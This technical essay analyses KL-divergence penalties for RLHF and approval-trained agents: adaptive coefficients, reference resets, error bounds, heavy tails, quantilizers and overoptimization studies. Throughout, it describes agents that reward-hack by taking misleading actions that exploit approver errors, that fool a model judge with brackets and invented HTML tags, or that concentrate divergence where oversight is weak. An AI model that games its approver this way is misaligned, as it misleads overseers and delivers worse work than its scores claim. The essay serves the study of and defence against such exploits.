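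The earlier agent's reference policy chooses a misleading action 2 percent of the time. At $\beta = 0.1$, the agent's optimal policy diverges from the reference by 0.97 nats and takes that action 36 percent of the time, so a budget of 0.97 nats gives the same policy. A budget above $\ln 50 \approx 3.91$ nats has no effect, because the agent can take the misleading action every time and stay within it.

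Suppose the approver doubles every score. If $\beta$ stays at 0.1, the agent behaves as it would have at 0.05 with the original scores, and takes the misleading action 92 percent of the time. If the developer instead fixes a limit on the KL divergence, the matching $\beta$ doubles to 0.2 and the policy doesn't change. A developer who fixes $\beta$ therefore also has to keep the scale of the approval scores fixed.

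### An adaptive coefficient

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, introduced a controller for $\beta$ in an early application of RLHF to language models. They had found that runs with the same $\beta$ but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made the trained models hard to compare. So for some experiments they chose a target divergence, $D^*$, and adjusted $\beta$ during training by comparing the target with the measured divergence, $D_t$. The controller first finds the relative error and limits it to 20 percent either way:

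$$e_t = \min\left(0.2,\ \max\left(-0.2,\ \frac{D_t}{D^*} - 1\right)\right).$$

It then changes the coefficient in proportion to this error, with a constant $K$ of 0.1:

$$\beta_{t+1} = (1 + K e_t)\,\beta_t.$$

The coefficient rises if the divergence is too high and falls if it is too low.

For example, suppose the target is 6 nats, the measured divergence is 9 nats and $\beta$ is 0.05. The relative error is $(9-6)/6 = 0.5$, which the limit reduces to 0.2. The new coefficient is $0.05 \times (1 + 0.1 \times 0.2) = 0.051$. Each update changes $\beta$ by at most 2 percent, so doubling it takes at least 35 updates.

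Ziegler and colleagues trained models to write 24-token story continuations, with KL targets of 6 nats for a vividly descriptive style and 10 nats for a positive one. For summaries, they instead fixed $\beta$ at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. They also rescaled the reward model's scores to have mean 0 and variance 1 on the original model's outputs, so at $\beta = 0.1$ each nat of KL lowers the reward by a tenth of a standard deviation of those scores.

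An agent can reach a target divergence without having found the best policy at that divergence. In a test with a known reward, Ziegler and colleagues estimated the highest reward available at each divergence. After 2 million training samples, their policies fell well short of that reward, and longer training closed most of the gap. Two runs can therefore reach the same divergence but gain different amounts of approval.

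### What adaptation does to the Bayesian reading

With a fixed $\beta$ of 0.1, an approval gap of 0.3 always counts as 20-to-1 evidence, and a gap of 0.6 counts as 400-to-1 evidence. A controller changes $\beta$ during training, so the strength of the evidence from a given gap depends on how far the policy has already moved from the reference. Each new $\beta$ also defines a different KL-regularized optimum, so the target distribution moves while the agent is approaching it.

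A controller can change $\beta$ a lot. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) used a PID controller, which responds to the current error, its accumulated total and its rate of change, to hold the divergence at 0.15. It did this because the same $\beta$ gives different divergences in models of different sizes. In one setting with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, $\beta$ had a median of 0.13 but ranged from 0.05 to 7.76. The same approval gap of 0.3 would count as evidence of about 400 to 1 at the lowest $\beta$ and 1.04 to 1 at the highest. The study's main findings also held with a fixed coefficient, so a controller can be adequate for comparing models even when its $\beta$ has no stable meaning as evidence.

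Weak evidence causes a more serious problem. If the approver sees almost no difference between actions, a Bayesian update should stay close to the prior, but a controller lowers $\beta$ until these tiny differences use up the KL budget. In the three-action example, if all the approvals were divided by 30, the controller would divide $\beta$ by 30 too. The policy at 0.97 nats would therefore be unchanged, with the misleading action still at 36 percent.

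A long period of low divergence can also weaken the penalty before the agent finds an exploit. If the divergence stays far below the target for 200 updates, Ziegler's controller cuts $\beta$ to under 2 percent of its starting value. If the agent then discovers a high-scoring exploit, the controller needs about 200 updates at its maximum rate to return $\beta$ to that value. A developer can keep the penalty from becoming this weak by setting a minimum for $\beta$.

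### An average can hide large departures

The controller measures divergence averaged over a batch. In RLHF the prompts in a batch usually call for broadly similar work, but an agent's actions vary much more. Most may be routine, such as opening a file or running a command, and changing them would gain little approval. A few may offer a chance to mislead the approver.

Suppose that in 99 of 100 situations every action gets equal approval, and in the other one the misleading action from the earlier example is available. At $\beta = 0.1$, the agent diverges from the reference by 0.97 nats in that situation and by nothing elsewhere, for an average of 0.0097. A developer sets a target of 0.02, which looks strict. Because the average is below the target, the controller reduces $\beta$ to about 0.072. The divergence in the rare situation then reaches 2 nats, and the probability of the misleading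 action there rises from 36 to 65 percent.

With a target of 0.04 nats, the agent can take the misleading action at every opportunity and still stay below the target, with an average divergence of only 0.039 nats. The controller therefore keeps lowering $\beta$ towards zero, and the penalty disappears. A chart of average divergence would still look reassuring.

A limit on the average KL divergence has one Lagrange multiplier, so every situation gets the same $\beta$, and the agent diverges from the reference where each nat gains the most approval. Some of the largest gains come from large approver errors, so divergence concentrates there. Recording the divergence for each situation, and inspecting the largest values along with the average, would reveal the concentration but wouldn't stop the controller from causing it.

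### Setting the penalty by situation

With a separate KL limit for each situation, the agent can't offset a large divergence on an exploit by staying close to the reference policy on routine actions. If the limit is 0.5 nats, an action that the reference policy takes 2 percent of the time can't rise above about 27 percent. But the limit applies equally to a correct action that the reference policy rarely takes. The agent will also diverge up to the limit whenever it can gain any approval, even where the differences in approval are too small to mean much.

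Setting a separate coefficient $\beta(s)$ for each state avoids this last problem. The developer could set it higher where the approver tends to make mistakes and lower where a program checks the result. This fits the Bayesian reading, which gives unreliable evidence less weight, but it requires an estimate of the approver's reliability from some other source. Myopic training also helps, because the agent gets no credit for reaching states with a low $\beta$, where exploits incur a smaller penalty. Full-horizon training would give the agent a reason to steer towards those states.

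*KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets the coefficient separately for each training example, though in a method that learns from fixed pairs of answers instead of letting the agent search for high scores. Training a separate model for every candidate $\beta$ would be too expensive, so the method estimates their policies from the relation

$$\pi^*_{\beta/\lambda}(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)^{1-\lambda}\,\pi^*_{\beta}(a \mid s)^{\lambda}.$$

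Here $\lambda$ is the factor by which the developer divides $\beta$. The relation is exact for complete actions at the optimum and approximate when applied token by token. A developer could also use it to estimate the policy under a weaker penalty with little compute, and look at samples from that estimate before deciding whether to train with the lower coefficient. In the misleading-action example, squaring the probabilities at $\beta = 0.1$, dividing by the reference probabilities and rescaling gives the policy at $\beta = 0.05$, where the misleading action has a probability of 92 percent.

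### Resetting the reference policy

A fixed reference can stall learning over a long training run. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), the penalty makes up a growing share of the training loss until the policy barely changes. The paper's remedy is to periodically replace the reference with a recent copy of the agent and restart the optimizer, clearing the stored averages that guide each parameter's updates. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, attributes this technique to ProRL (Prolonged Reinforcement Learning, 2025) and reports that ordinary training on verifiable rewards stalls after a few hundred steps. Resetting the reference allows training to continue while still penalizing sudden changes.

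They also weaken the penalty toward the original model, by an amount that follows directly from the formula for the optimum. After one full round of training,

$$\pi_1(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\,e^{r(s,a)/\beta}.$$

If $\pi_1$ becomes the new reference and the approvals stay the same, the next round multiplies by the exponential again:

$$\pi_2(a \mid s) \propto \pi_1(a \mid s)\,e^{r(s,a)/\beta} \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\,e^{2r(s,a)/\beta}.$$

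After $k$ rounds the exponent is $kr/\beta$, the same as after one round at $\beta/k$, so ten rounds at 0.5 are equivalent to one at 0.05. In Bayesian terms, the agent has updated ten times on the same judgement, including any error in it. If the coefficient changes between rounds, the reciprocals add, so a round at 0.5 followed by one at 0.25 has the same effect as one round at $1/(2+4) \approx 0.17$.

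Developers who record only the divergence from the current reference can miss how far the policy has moved from the original model over several resets. In the three-action example, ten full rounds at $\beta = 0.5$ raise the probability of the misleading action from 2 to 92 percent. No round moves the policy more than 0.06 nats from the reference it started with, yet the final policy is 3.35 nats from the original. Developers who reset the reference should keep the original model and continue measuring the policy's divergence from it.

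The rule assumes that each round reaches its optimum and that the penalty has the gradient of the intended divergence. *Scaling Up RL* puts the K3 estimate in the loss, where its gradient is that of the KL divergence with the two policies swapped, so the paper's rounds don't combine exactly by this rule.

There is also evidence that resets do more than lower $\beta$. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) derive the same $\beta/k$ equivalence in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* and then test it. They trained models to summarize Reddit posts using one reward model and judged the results with a stronger one, which stood in for true human preference. A 1-billion-parameter Pythia model beat the reference summaries 78.1 percent of the time with resets, compared with 62.2 percent with a fixed reference policy. No fixed value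 of $\beta$ that they tried matched the resets. Resets improved three of their four models by 8 to 16 points, and the fourth did about equally well either way.

Ackermann and colleagues think exploits tend to lie on narrow peaks of the reward, and that long training rounds steer the policy away from them. Within each round the reward rose quickly and levelled off. If training continued past that point, the gradient shrank and the policy settled in a region where small changes to its parameters made little difference to the reward. The training reward model was also more accurate on the outputs the policy then produced. If they are right, resetting the reference after long rounds could be safer than the algebra implies, but resetting it early would weaken the penalty without steering the policy away from exploits.

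### A selective penalty with a moving reference

GARDO (Gated and Adaptive Regularization with Diversity-aware Optimization), which He, Ye and colleagues (2025) developed for text-to-image models, combines resets of the reference policy with a penalty on only some outputs. They argue that only outputs with a misleadingly high reward need a penalty, and that penalizing the rest slows learning for no benefit.

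GARDO ranks each image within its batch under the training reward and under two other scoring models. If an image ranks much higher under the training reward than under the other two on average, GARDO treats the image's reward as uncertain, and it penalizes roughly the most uncertain tenth of the batch. It resets the reference when the divergence passes a threshold or after a set number of steps, whichever comes first.

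The experiments used an image model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, trained on two rewards. One measured whether the image contained the requested text, and the other measured whether it showed the right objects in the right arrangement. HPSv3, a separate model of human preferences, was used to check overall quality.

| Training | Text score | HPSv3 after text training | Object score | HPSv3 after object training |
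|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.58 | 9.70 | 0.63 | 9.70 |
| No penalty | 0.92 | 8.32 | 0.94 | 6.91 |
| Every image penalized, β = 0.01 | 0.86 | 9.89 | 0.81 | 10.17 |
| Selective penalty and resets, β = 0.04 | 0.91 | 9.22 | 0.95 | 8.61 |
| The same, with a bonus for variety | 0.92 | 9.75 | 0.95 | 9.27 |

The selective penalty with resets kept almost all of the gain in the training score and avoided about three fifths of the loss in quality. The ordinary penalty protected quality better, but the model learned more slowly. After training on images of one to nine objects, the model trained with GARDO drew ten objects correctly 38 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent for the original model and 9 percent with an ordinary penalty at $\beta = 0.04$.

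He and colleagues also report results on five scoring models that the training did not optimize, but GARDO uses two of them to choose which images to penalize. HPSv3 is a fairer test because it is not one of those two. They say the method's main limitation is its dependence on extra scoring models.

For an agent trained on approval, this dependence is critical. Suppose the selection works perfectly in the three-action example and penalizes only the misleading action, at $\beta = 0.1$. The agent can take the sound action for free and earn 0.6, so at the optimum the misleading action's share is

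$$0.02\,\exp\left(\frac{0.9-0.6}{0.1} - 1\right) = 0.02\,e^{2} \approx 0.15.$$

That is well below the 36 percent under an ordinary penalty. But if the other scoring models make the same mistake as the approver, the penalty doesn't apply to the misleading action and the agent takes it every time. A reset can have the same result even when the selection works. The misleading action's new reference probability would be 15 percent, and the agent would come to take it every time in the next full round.

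Resetting the reference when divergence reaches a threshold adds to this risk. An agent that discovers an exploit moves away from the reference, which can trigger a reset. The new reference then includes the exploit, so the penalty discourages the agent from dropping it. Before each reset, a developer would need an independent reason to trust the new reference.

### Which developers keep the penalty

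Early RLHF projects tuned $\beta$ by asking people to rate the results. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) found the best ratings at about 0.01 to 0.02 and poor results at 0 and 2. Since then, developers' choices have differed mostly by the type of reward. According to Lambert, developers have largely replaced adaptive controllers with a small fixed $\beta$ or no penalty. The training library TRL no longer includes an adaptive controller, and another library, open-instruct, uses a fixed $\beta$ of 0.05.

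For rewards that a program can check, many developers have dropped the penalty. Ackermann and colleagues cite the 2025 reports on GLM-4.5 and Olmo as examples, but note that a 2025 Kimi report kept the penalty for stability. Lambert reports that the later Kimi recipes, from K2 to K3, use neither a penalty nor a reference policy. *Scaling Up RL* keeps the penalty for reasoning tasks and resets the reference policy during training.

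The 2026 recipes for tool-using agents that dropped the penalty, such as GLM-5's, instead guard against drift between the model being trained and the slightly different copy that generates its training data. Lambert explains that this drift is now the more pressing problem in long episodes. In TMax, his own recipe for terminal agents, instability grew once episodes exceeded 10 turns and did not appear below 5.

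Ackermann and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward on grade-school mathematics. In one version, a program checked the answer and its format. In the other, a small language model that could see the correct answer scored the solution from 1 to 5. The table gives the agents' true accuracy in percent. The last column is for the researchers' proposed replacement for the KL penalty, a penalty on the size of the training gradient.

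| Reward and agent size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program, 0.5 billion parameters | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| Program, 1.5 billion | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| Model as judge, 0.5 billion | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| Model as judge, 1.5 billion | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

The KL penalty was useless or harmful with the program. With the judge, the larger agent's accuracy fell almost to zero without a penalty and rose to 55.5 percent with one. In the judge experiments with the smaller agent, an unpenalized agent filled its answers with brackets and invented HTML tags and received high scores. The agent exploited the judge within a single action, and the judge plays the same role as an approver, so the result supports keeping the penalty in training on approval. The gradient penalty did even better, though Ackermann and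 colleagues warn that it could favour an exploit that lies on a broad peak.

### Tuning against exploits that nobody has detected

Farquhar and colleagues object that the right strength for a KL penalty is hard to judge, especially when the overseer can't detect reward hacking as it happens. They suggest relying on such penalties only in low-risk settings.

The formula for the optimum shows that lowering $\beta$ never lowers the optimal policy's expected approval, and raises it whenever approvals differ among the actions the policy takes. A developer who measures success only by the approver's score will therefore always favour the weakest penalty. To choose $\beta$ well, the developer needs to know how much approval each action deserves. Suppose that in the three-action example the sound and poor actions deserve the approval they receive. The best $\beta$ is then about 0.28 if the misleading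 action deserves 0, and about 0.15 if it deserves 0.5.

In Ziegler and colleagues' work on summarization, human raters preferred the trained model's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96 percent of the time. The model had mostly learned to copy sentences from the posts, and the researchers concluded that some raters had been checking for copying as a quick test of accuracy. Tuning $\beta$ on those raters' preferences would have rewarded more copying.

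One reply is to audit a sample of actions much more carefully than the approver can. Ziegler and colleagues did something like this after training, when they counted copied sentences and checked 30 summaries from each dataset for accuracy themselves. They found that their models were copying, but also that 26 of 30 Reddit summaries and 29 of 30 news summaries were accurate, far more than for the models that paraphrased. Copying therefore had a real benefit, and the researchers still had to decide how much of it they wanted.

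If an exploit appears in one action in 1,000, an auditor sampling at random has to examine about 3,000 actions to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. Looking first at the actions whose probability has risen most relative to the reference policy can reduce the work. If every instance falls in the top 1 percent on this measure, 29 actions sampled at random from that group give the same chance. This search would miss an exploit that the reference policy already used often, and wording changes in long actions could crowd exploits out of the top of the list.

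An audit can also use evidence that MONA excludes from approval, such as what happened after the action. Using the audit to choose among four values of $\beta$ passes at most two bits of information about outcomes into training, far less than rewarding every action based on its outcome would. Repeatedly changing the approver's scores in response to audits would also pass much more.

Even so, an audit only helps if the auditor can recognize the exploit. Farquhar and colleagues are most concerned about agents whose actions no human can evaluate. Audits answer the objection when the approver lacks time, tools or information, but not when no available judge would do better.

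Developers can also choose $\beta$ in a trial with a weak approver and a strong one. Ackermann and colleagues did this with two reward models, using a separate judge to search for the best strength of each penalty. Such a trial shows how the penalty performs against known errors, but the chosen $\beta$ may not transfer to other models or approvers. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight* found that the same coefficient gives different divergences at different model sizes, and a stronger approver may make different kinds of mistakes.

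Warning signs that don't require a true score are also worth watching. In the experiments with a model as judge, the gradient grew as the agent began to fool the judge. A developer could stop training when this happens and inspect the latest actions. But the same researchers warn that this signal could mislead if an exploit lies on a broad peak, so a gradient that doesn't grow is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

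Finally, a developer can plant a flaw in the approver and measure how large $\beta$ must be to keep the agent from exploiting it, but that value may be too small for a larger flaw. If the planted flaw gives a bad action a lead of 0.3, as in the three-action example, a $\beta$ above 0.084 keeps that action less common than the sound one. An undiscovered flaw that gives a lead of 0.6 would need a $\beta$ above 0.169 at the same reference probabilities.

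## How far the penalty limits gains from the approver's errors

A developer can't tune $\beta$ against exploits that nobody has found, so a guarantee that holds for any exploit would be useful. One such guarantee is that, if individual approver errors are bounded, a given KL divergence from the reference policy limits how much the average error can rise.

### A bound on the average error

Let $\epsilon(a)$ be the approver error on action $a$ in a fixed situation. The identity behind the KL-regularized optimum implies that no policy can score more than $\beta\log Z(s)$ on the penalized objective. The algebra works for any function of the action, so we can replace approval with $t\,\epsilon(a)$, for any positive number $t$, and set $\beta$ to 1:

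$$t\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\epsilon] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[e^{t\epsilon}\right].$$

This is the *Donsker-Varadhan inequality*. Let $\bar\epsilon$ be the average error under the reference policy. Subtracting $t\bar\epsilon$ from both sides and dividing by $t$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\epsilon] - \bar\epsilon \le \frac{1}{t}\left(D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[e^{t(\epsilon-\bar\epsilon)}\right]\right).$$

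If all errors lie within a range of width one, the logarithm on the right is at most $t^2/8$, by a standard result called Hoeffding's lemma. The right side is then at most $D_{\mathrm{KL}}/t + t/8$, which is smallest at $t = \sqrt{8D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$. The result is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\epsilon] - \bar\epsilon \le \sqrt{\frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}{2}}.$$

The table compares this bound with an exploit that has an error of 1 and that the reference policy takes once in 1,000 attempts. All other actions have no error.

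| KL divergence (nats) | Bound on the rise in average error | Highest possible rate of the exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1% |
| 0.02 | 0.10 | 1.2% |
| 0.125 | 0.25 | 4.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 12.8% |
| 2 | 1.00 | 38.6% |

At 2 nats or more, the bound gives no information, because the average error can't rise by more than its whole range anyway. Below 2 nats, the bound can be quite loose for a rare exploit. It is nearly exact for an exploit that the reference policy takes half the time, since 0.02 nats is enough to raise the exploit's rate from 50 to about 60 percent.

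The bound limits only an average, so the worst action can still become much more common. At 0.02 nats, the exploit in the table is already 12 times as common as before. The bound also limits only the rise in error, so it doesn't apply to exploits that the reference policy already favours.

If approval and deserved approval both lie between 0 and 1, an error can be anywhere from $-1$ to 1. The range of errors then has a width of 2 rather than 1, which doubles the bound.

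The penalty limits real improvement in the same way. If deserved approval has a range of width one, its average can't rise by more than $\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$. A developer who keeps the divergence to 0.02 nats, so that errors add at most 0.1, also limits the agent's real gains to 0.1.

A developer who fixes $\beta$ instead of the divergence gets a weaker guarantee. If approval has a range of width one, its variance never exceeds 1/4, so the KL-regularized optimum is at most $1/(8\beta^2)$ nats from the reference policy. The average error can then rise by at most $1/(4\beta)$. At $\beta = 0.1$ this limit is 2.5, which is too large to rule anything out. Guaranteeing a rise of at most 0.1 would require a $\beta$ of at least 2.5.

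### Estimating the spread of errors

The limit can be tighter if we know how errors are distributed under the reference policy. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) applies the same inequality to normally distributed rewards with standard deviation $\sigma$. The largest possible gain is then $\sigma\sqrt{2D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, which equals the bound above when $\sigma$ is 1/2.

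This formula can give a limit that is far too low when the standard deviation of the approver's errors is measured on a sample of reference actions. Suppose that, in the three-action example, the misleading action deserves no approval and the approver scores the other two correctly. The error is then 0.9 on 2 percent of the reference policy's actions and zero on the rest, so the standard deviation is 0.126. At $\beta = 0.1$ the agent moves 0.97 nats from the reference. The average error rises by 0.31, but the formula, which assumes a normal distribution, gives a limit of 0.18. The bound for a limited range, scaled to a width of 0.9, is 0.63, which is loose but correct.

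A rare, large error adds little to the standard deviation, but training makes that error more common. To get a trustworthy limit, a developer therefore needs to know how large the rarest errors can be.

### Errors with heavy tails

The bound fails if errors can be arbitrarily large and large ones are not rare enough. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows how completely it can fail. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

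A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential:

$$\lim_{x\to\infty} e^{tx}\,P(\epsilon > x) = \infty \quad\text{for every } t > 0.$$

Otherwise it is *light-tailed*. The normal distribution is light-tailed, and so is any distribution with an upper limit. Power laws, where the probability of exceeding $x$ falls as $1/x^3$, for example, are heavy-tailed.

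Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are light-tailed, limiting the divergence also limits the average error, and the rise in average error shrinks to zero as the divergence does. When errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average error even with a divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

To construct such a policy, choose a high threshold $x$ and raise the total probability of errors above it to $c/x$, for some constant $c$. Keep the relative probabilities of those actions the same, and scale down everything else to make room. These actions contribute at least $c$ to the average error, because each has an error above $x$. The divergence is roughly

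$$\frac{c}{x}\,\log\frac{c/x}{P(\epsilon > x)}.$$

The table shows the result for $c = 10$ with a power law, $P(\epsilon > x) = 1/x^3$, and a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. The average error rises by about 10 or more in every row.

| Threshold | New probability of exceeding it | KL with power-law errors (nats) | KL with normal errors (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | about 500 |
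| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | about 5,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | about 5 million |

With a higher threshold, the agent needs the extreme actions less often to get the same gain, but those actions are also rarer under the reference policy. Under the power law, the first effect is larger and the divergence shrinks, because it depends only on the logarithm of the actions' rarity. Under the normal distribution, large errors become rare so quickly that the divergence keeps growing as the threshold rises.

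Kwa and colleagues extend the result to a language model that writes one token at a time and is scored on the finished text, like an agent whose approver scores a single action. If real quality is light-tailed, a policy this close to the reference produces work of about the same quality as the reference does, while its score grows without limit. The formula for the KL-regularized optimum also fails, because $Z(s)$ is infinite at every $\beta$.

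The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary penalized training would more likely increase both the reward and the divergence, and real quality might still improve in that case. They are more worried about training that holds the divergence at a fixed target, as an adaptive controller does. In their toy model, the agent can adjust the quality of its normal work, how often it cheats and how severely. Once most of its reward comes from cheating, it gains reward by cheating more severely, and it can stay within the divergence limit by letting the quality of its normal work fall.

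### Light tails are not enough

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if errors and real quality are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, the optimal policy's real quality grows without limit as $\beta$ falls. They acknowledge that independence probably doesn't hold in practice. An approver's mistakes are likely to vary with the kind of work.

In one of their examples, real quality follows a normal distribution, and the approver is right on average at every level of quality. The approver scores very good and very bad actions perfectly but makes large, normally distributed errors on middling ones. The highest scores go mostly to middling actions that the approver overrates, so past a certain point stricter selection hardly improves quality.

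Kwa and colleagues tested for light or heavy tails in the scores of two reward models, one based on the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model and the other called Starling 7B-alpha. Each model scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 texts written by the chat model Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia scores on random tokens and the Starling scores on Llama's texts looked roughly normal. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors, though they don't prove it.

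Sampling rarely reaches extreme scores, so Kwa and colleagues also searched for token sequences that Starling scores unusually high. A policy that wrote the best one 1 percent of the time, and otherwise behaved like Llama, would diverge from Llama by 13.35 nats and gain only about 0.026 in average reward. This exploit is very poor mainly because Llama would almost never write such a sequence. If the reference policy already used an exploit once in 1,000 attempts, raising that rate to 1 percent would take only 0.014 nats. The search is therefore weak evidence about exploits in fluent, ordinary text, and Kwa and colleagues say they could not rule out heavy tails.

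### Bounded approval and unbounded harm

An approver who scores every action between 0 and 1 avoids the heavy-tailed failure, because the agent can't get a high average from extremely rare, enormous scores. But a bounded score can still be wrong, and a common exploit can still earn the maximum.

Bounding the scores can also introduce an error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent whose financial returns are heavy-tailed. If a developer clips its reward to a fixed range, the agent no longer has a reason to consider very large gains or losses. Similarly, when an approver scores single actions, a catastrophic action and a merely useless one may both deserve 0. If the approver mistakenly gives each a 1, the error is 1 in both cases.

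The bound on approver error therefore doesn't limit harm. Suppose the reference policy takes a disastrous action once in a million attempts, and the action does a million units of harm, so the average harm is 1 unit per attempt. A policy with 0.5 nats of divergence from the reference could take this action about 5 percent of the time, raising the average harm to about 50,000 units.

### Capping each action with a quantilizer

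Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed another kind of limit. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announces her work, illustrates the problem using the example of an agent whose task is to make money on the stock market and that doesn't care whether it causes a crash. Her *quantilizer* ranks the reference policy's actions by score and picks at random from the top fraction $q$, keeping their relative probabilities. At $q = 1$ it imitates the reference policy, and as $q$ approaches 0 it gets closer to always choosing the highest-scoring action.

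No action can become more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was under the reference policy. If harm is never negative, the average harm also can't exceed $1/q$ times the reference policy's. With $q = 0.1$, the disastrous action rises to at most one in 100,000 attempts, and the average harm to at most 10 units. The developer doesn't need to know which actions are harmful or how harmful they are, but the reference policy has to be safe enough that ten times its average harm is acceptable.

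In the three-action example, a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ draws from the top 10 percent of the reference policy's choices. The misleading action makes up 2 of those 10 percentage points and the sound action the other 8, so the agent takes the misleading action 20 percent of the time. A KL penalty that moved the agent equally far from the reference would let it take the misleading action about 23 percent of the time. The two methods differ much more for rare actions, because a quantilizer limits each action's probability separately.

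When approval is bounded, a KL penalty also implies a cap at the optimum. The cap is $e^{1/\beta}$ if approval has a range of one, but keeping it as low as ten would require a $\beta$ of about 0.43. Taylor showed that the quantilizer gets the highest average score of any policy for a given cap, and the LessWrong post *when to use quantilization* explains this result. For a developer worried about rare disasters, the cap is a better guarantee than a KL limit.

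*Best-of-n sampling* is a simpler method with a similar cap. It draws $n$ answers from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest score. An answer must be drawn to be chosen, so no answer can become more than $n$ times as likely as it was under the reference policy. The first large study of how real quality changes with KL divergence used best-of-n sampling as one of its two methods.

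### Real quality rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a language model optimizes an imperfect reward model for too long. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label pairs of answers instead. They trained "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels. They then optimized GPT-3 models against the proxies, using best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

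The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gold scores well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(A - B\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(A - B\log d).$$

The constants $A$ and $B$ depend on the method and the proxy. In the reinforcement learning formula, the gold score is highest at $d = e^{A/B-1}$. Larger proxies had a smaller $B$, so the peak was higher and came at a larger $d$. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results of an experiment that went to about 10 nats.

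If the proxy were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, part of every gain in the proxy score would come from noise, but the gold score would keep rising. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in the gold score to answers unlike those they trained the proxy on. For example, a proxy might learn that longer answers are better and continue to reward length past the point where it helps. Given the light tails they measured, Kwa and colleagues also think dependence between errors and quality explains the fall.

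Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to reach similar scores. Many changes to a policy increase the divergence without affecting the reward, while a small, well-aimed change can affect the reward a lot. They therefore warn against using KL divergence to compare how strongly different methods optimize. A KL limit that is safe for one training method may be too loose or too strict for another.

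*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted these results well, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well, so the exact shape of the curve is less certain than the rise and fall.

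### A penalty that acted like early stopping

Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. In one experiment, they varied the penalty using a policy and a proxy with 1.2 billion parameters each. At any given divergence, the gold score was about the same with or without the penalty. A stronger penalty made training settle at a smaller divergence, much like stopping an unpenalized run early. The penalty also raised the proxy score at a given divergence, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores.

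If this holds generally, a developer could replace the penalty by stopping training when the gold score peaks. But finding that peak requires access to the gold score, because the approver's scores would keep rising after it. The penalty makes the run settle without anyone having to notice the peak, though choosing a good $\beta$ requires similar knowledge.

Gao and colleagues caution that the result could be particularly sensitive to their training settings. They trained with PPO, which limits each update and so also slows the policy's departure from the original model. They don't know why this limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit KL penalty. They also say their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, so the curves may not hold for models that can.

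### How much divergence an approver can support

Aouad and colleagues ask how the useful amount of divergence depends on the data behind a reward model. In their theoretical model, each possible answer has an independent, normally distributed quality, and the developer learns about quality only from $M$ comparisons between pairs of answers. If a fraction $p$ of all answers is relevant to a given prompt, the average gain in real quality is at most

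$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{D_{\mathrm{KL}},\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The comparisons contain too little information to support further gains beyond a divergence of about $\log(pM)$. A hundred times as many comparisons would raise this limit by only about 4.6 nats.

In the experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold scores, and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each number of comparisons $M$, the researchers found the highest gold score that best-of-n sampling could reach with up to 8,192 answers per prompt. For the smallest proxy without noise in the comparisons, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2 percent of the variation in this peak, compared with 99.0 percent for $\log M$ and 80.3 percent for $\sqrt{M}$. More comparisons therefore brought sharply diminishing returns, although for this proxy the predicted curve fit barely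 better than a plain logarithm.

Aouad and colleagues got similar results by reweighting the sampled answers with the formula for the KL-regularized optimum. They didn't train any policies against the proxies, so their results describe only the target of penalized training.

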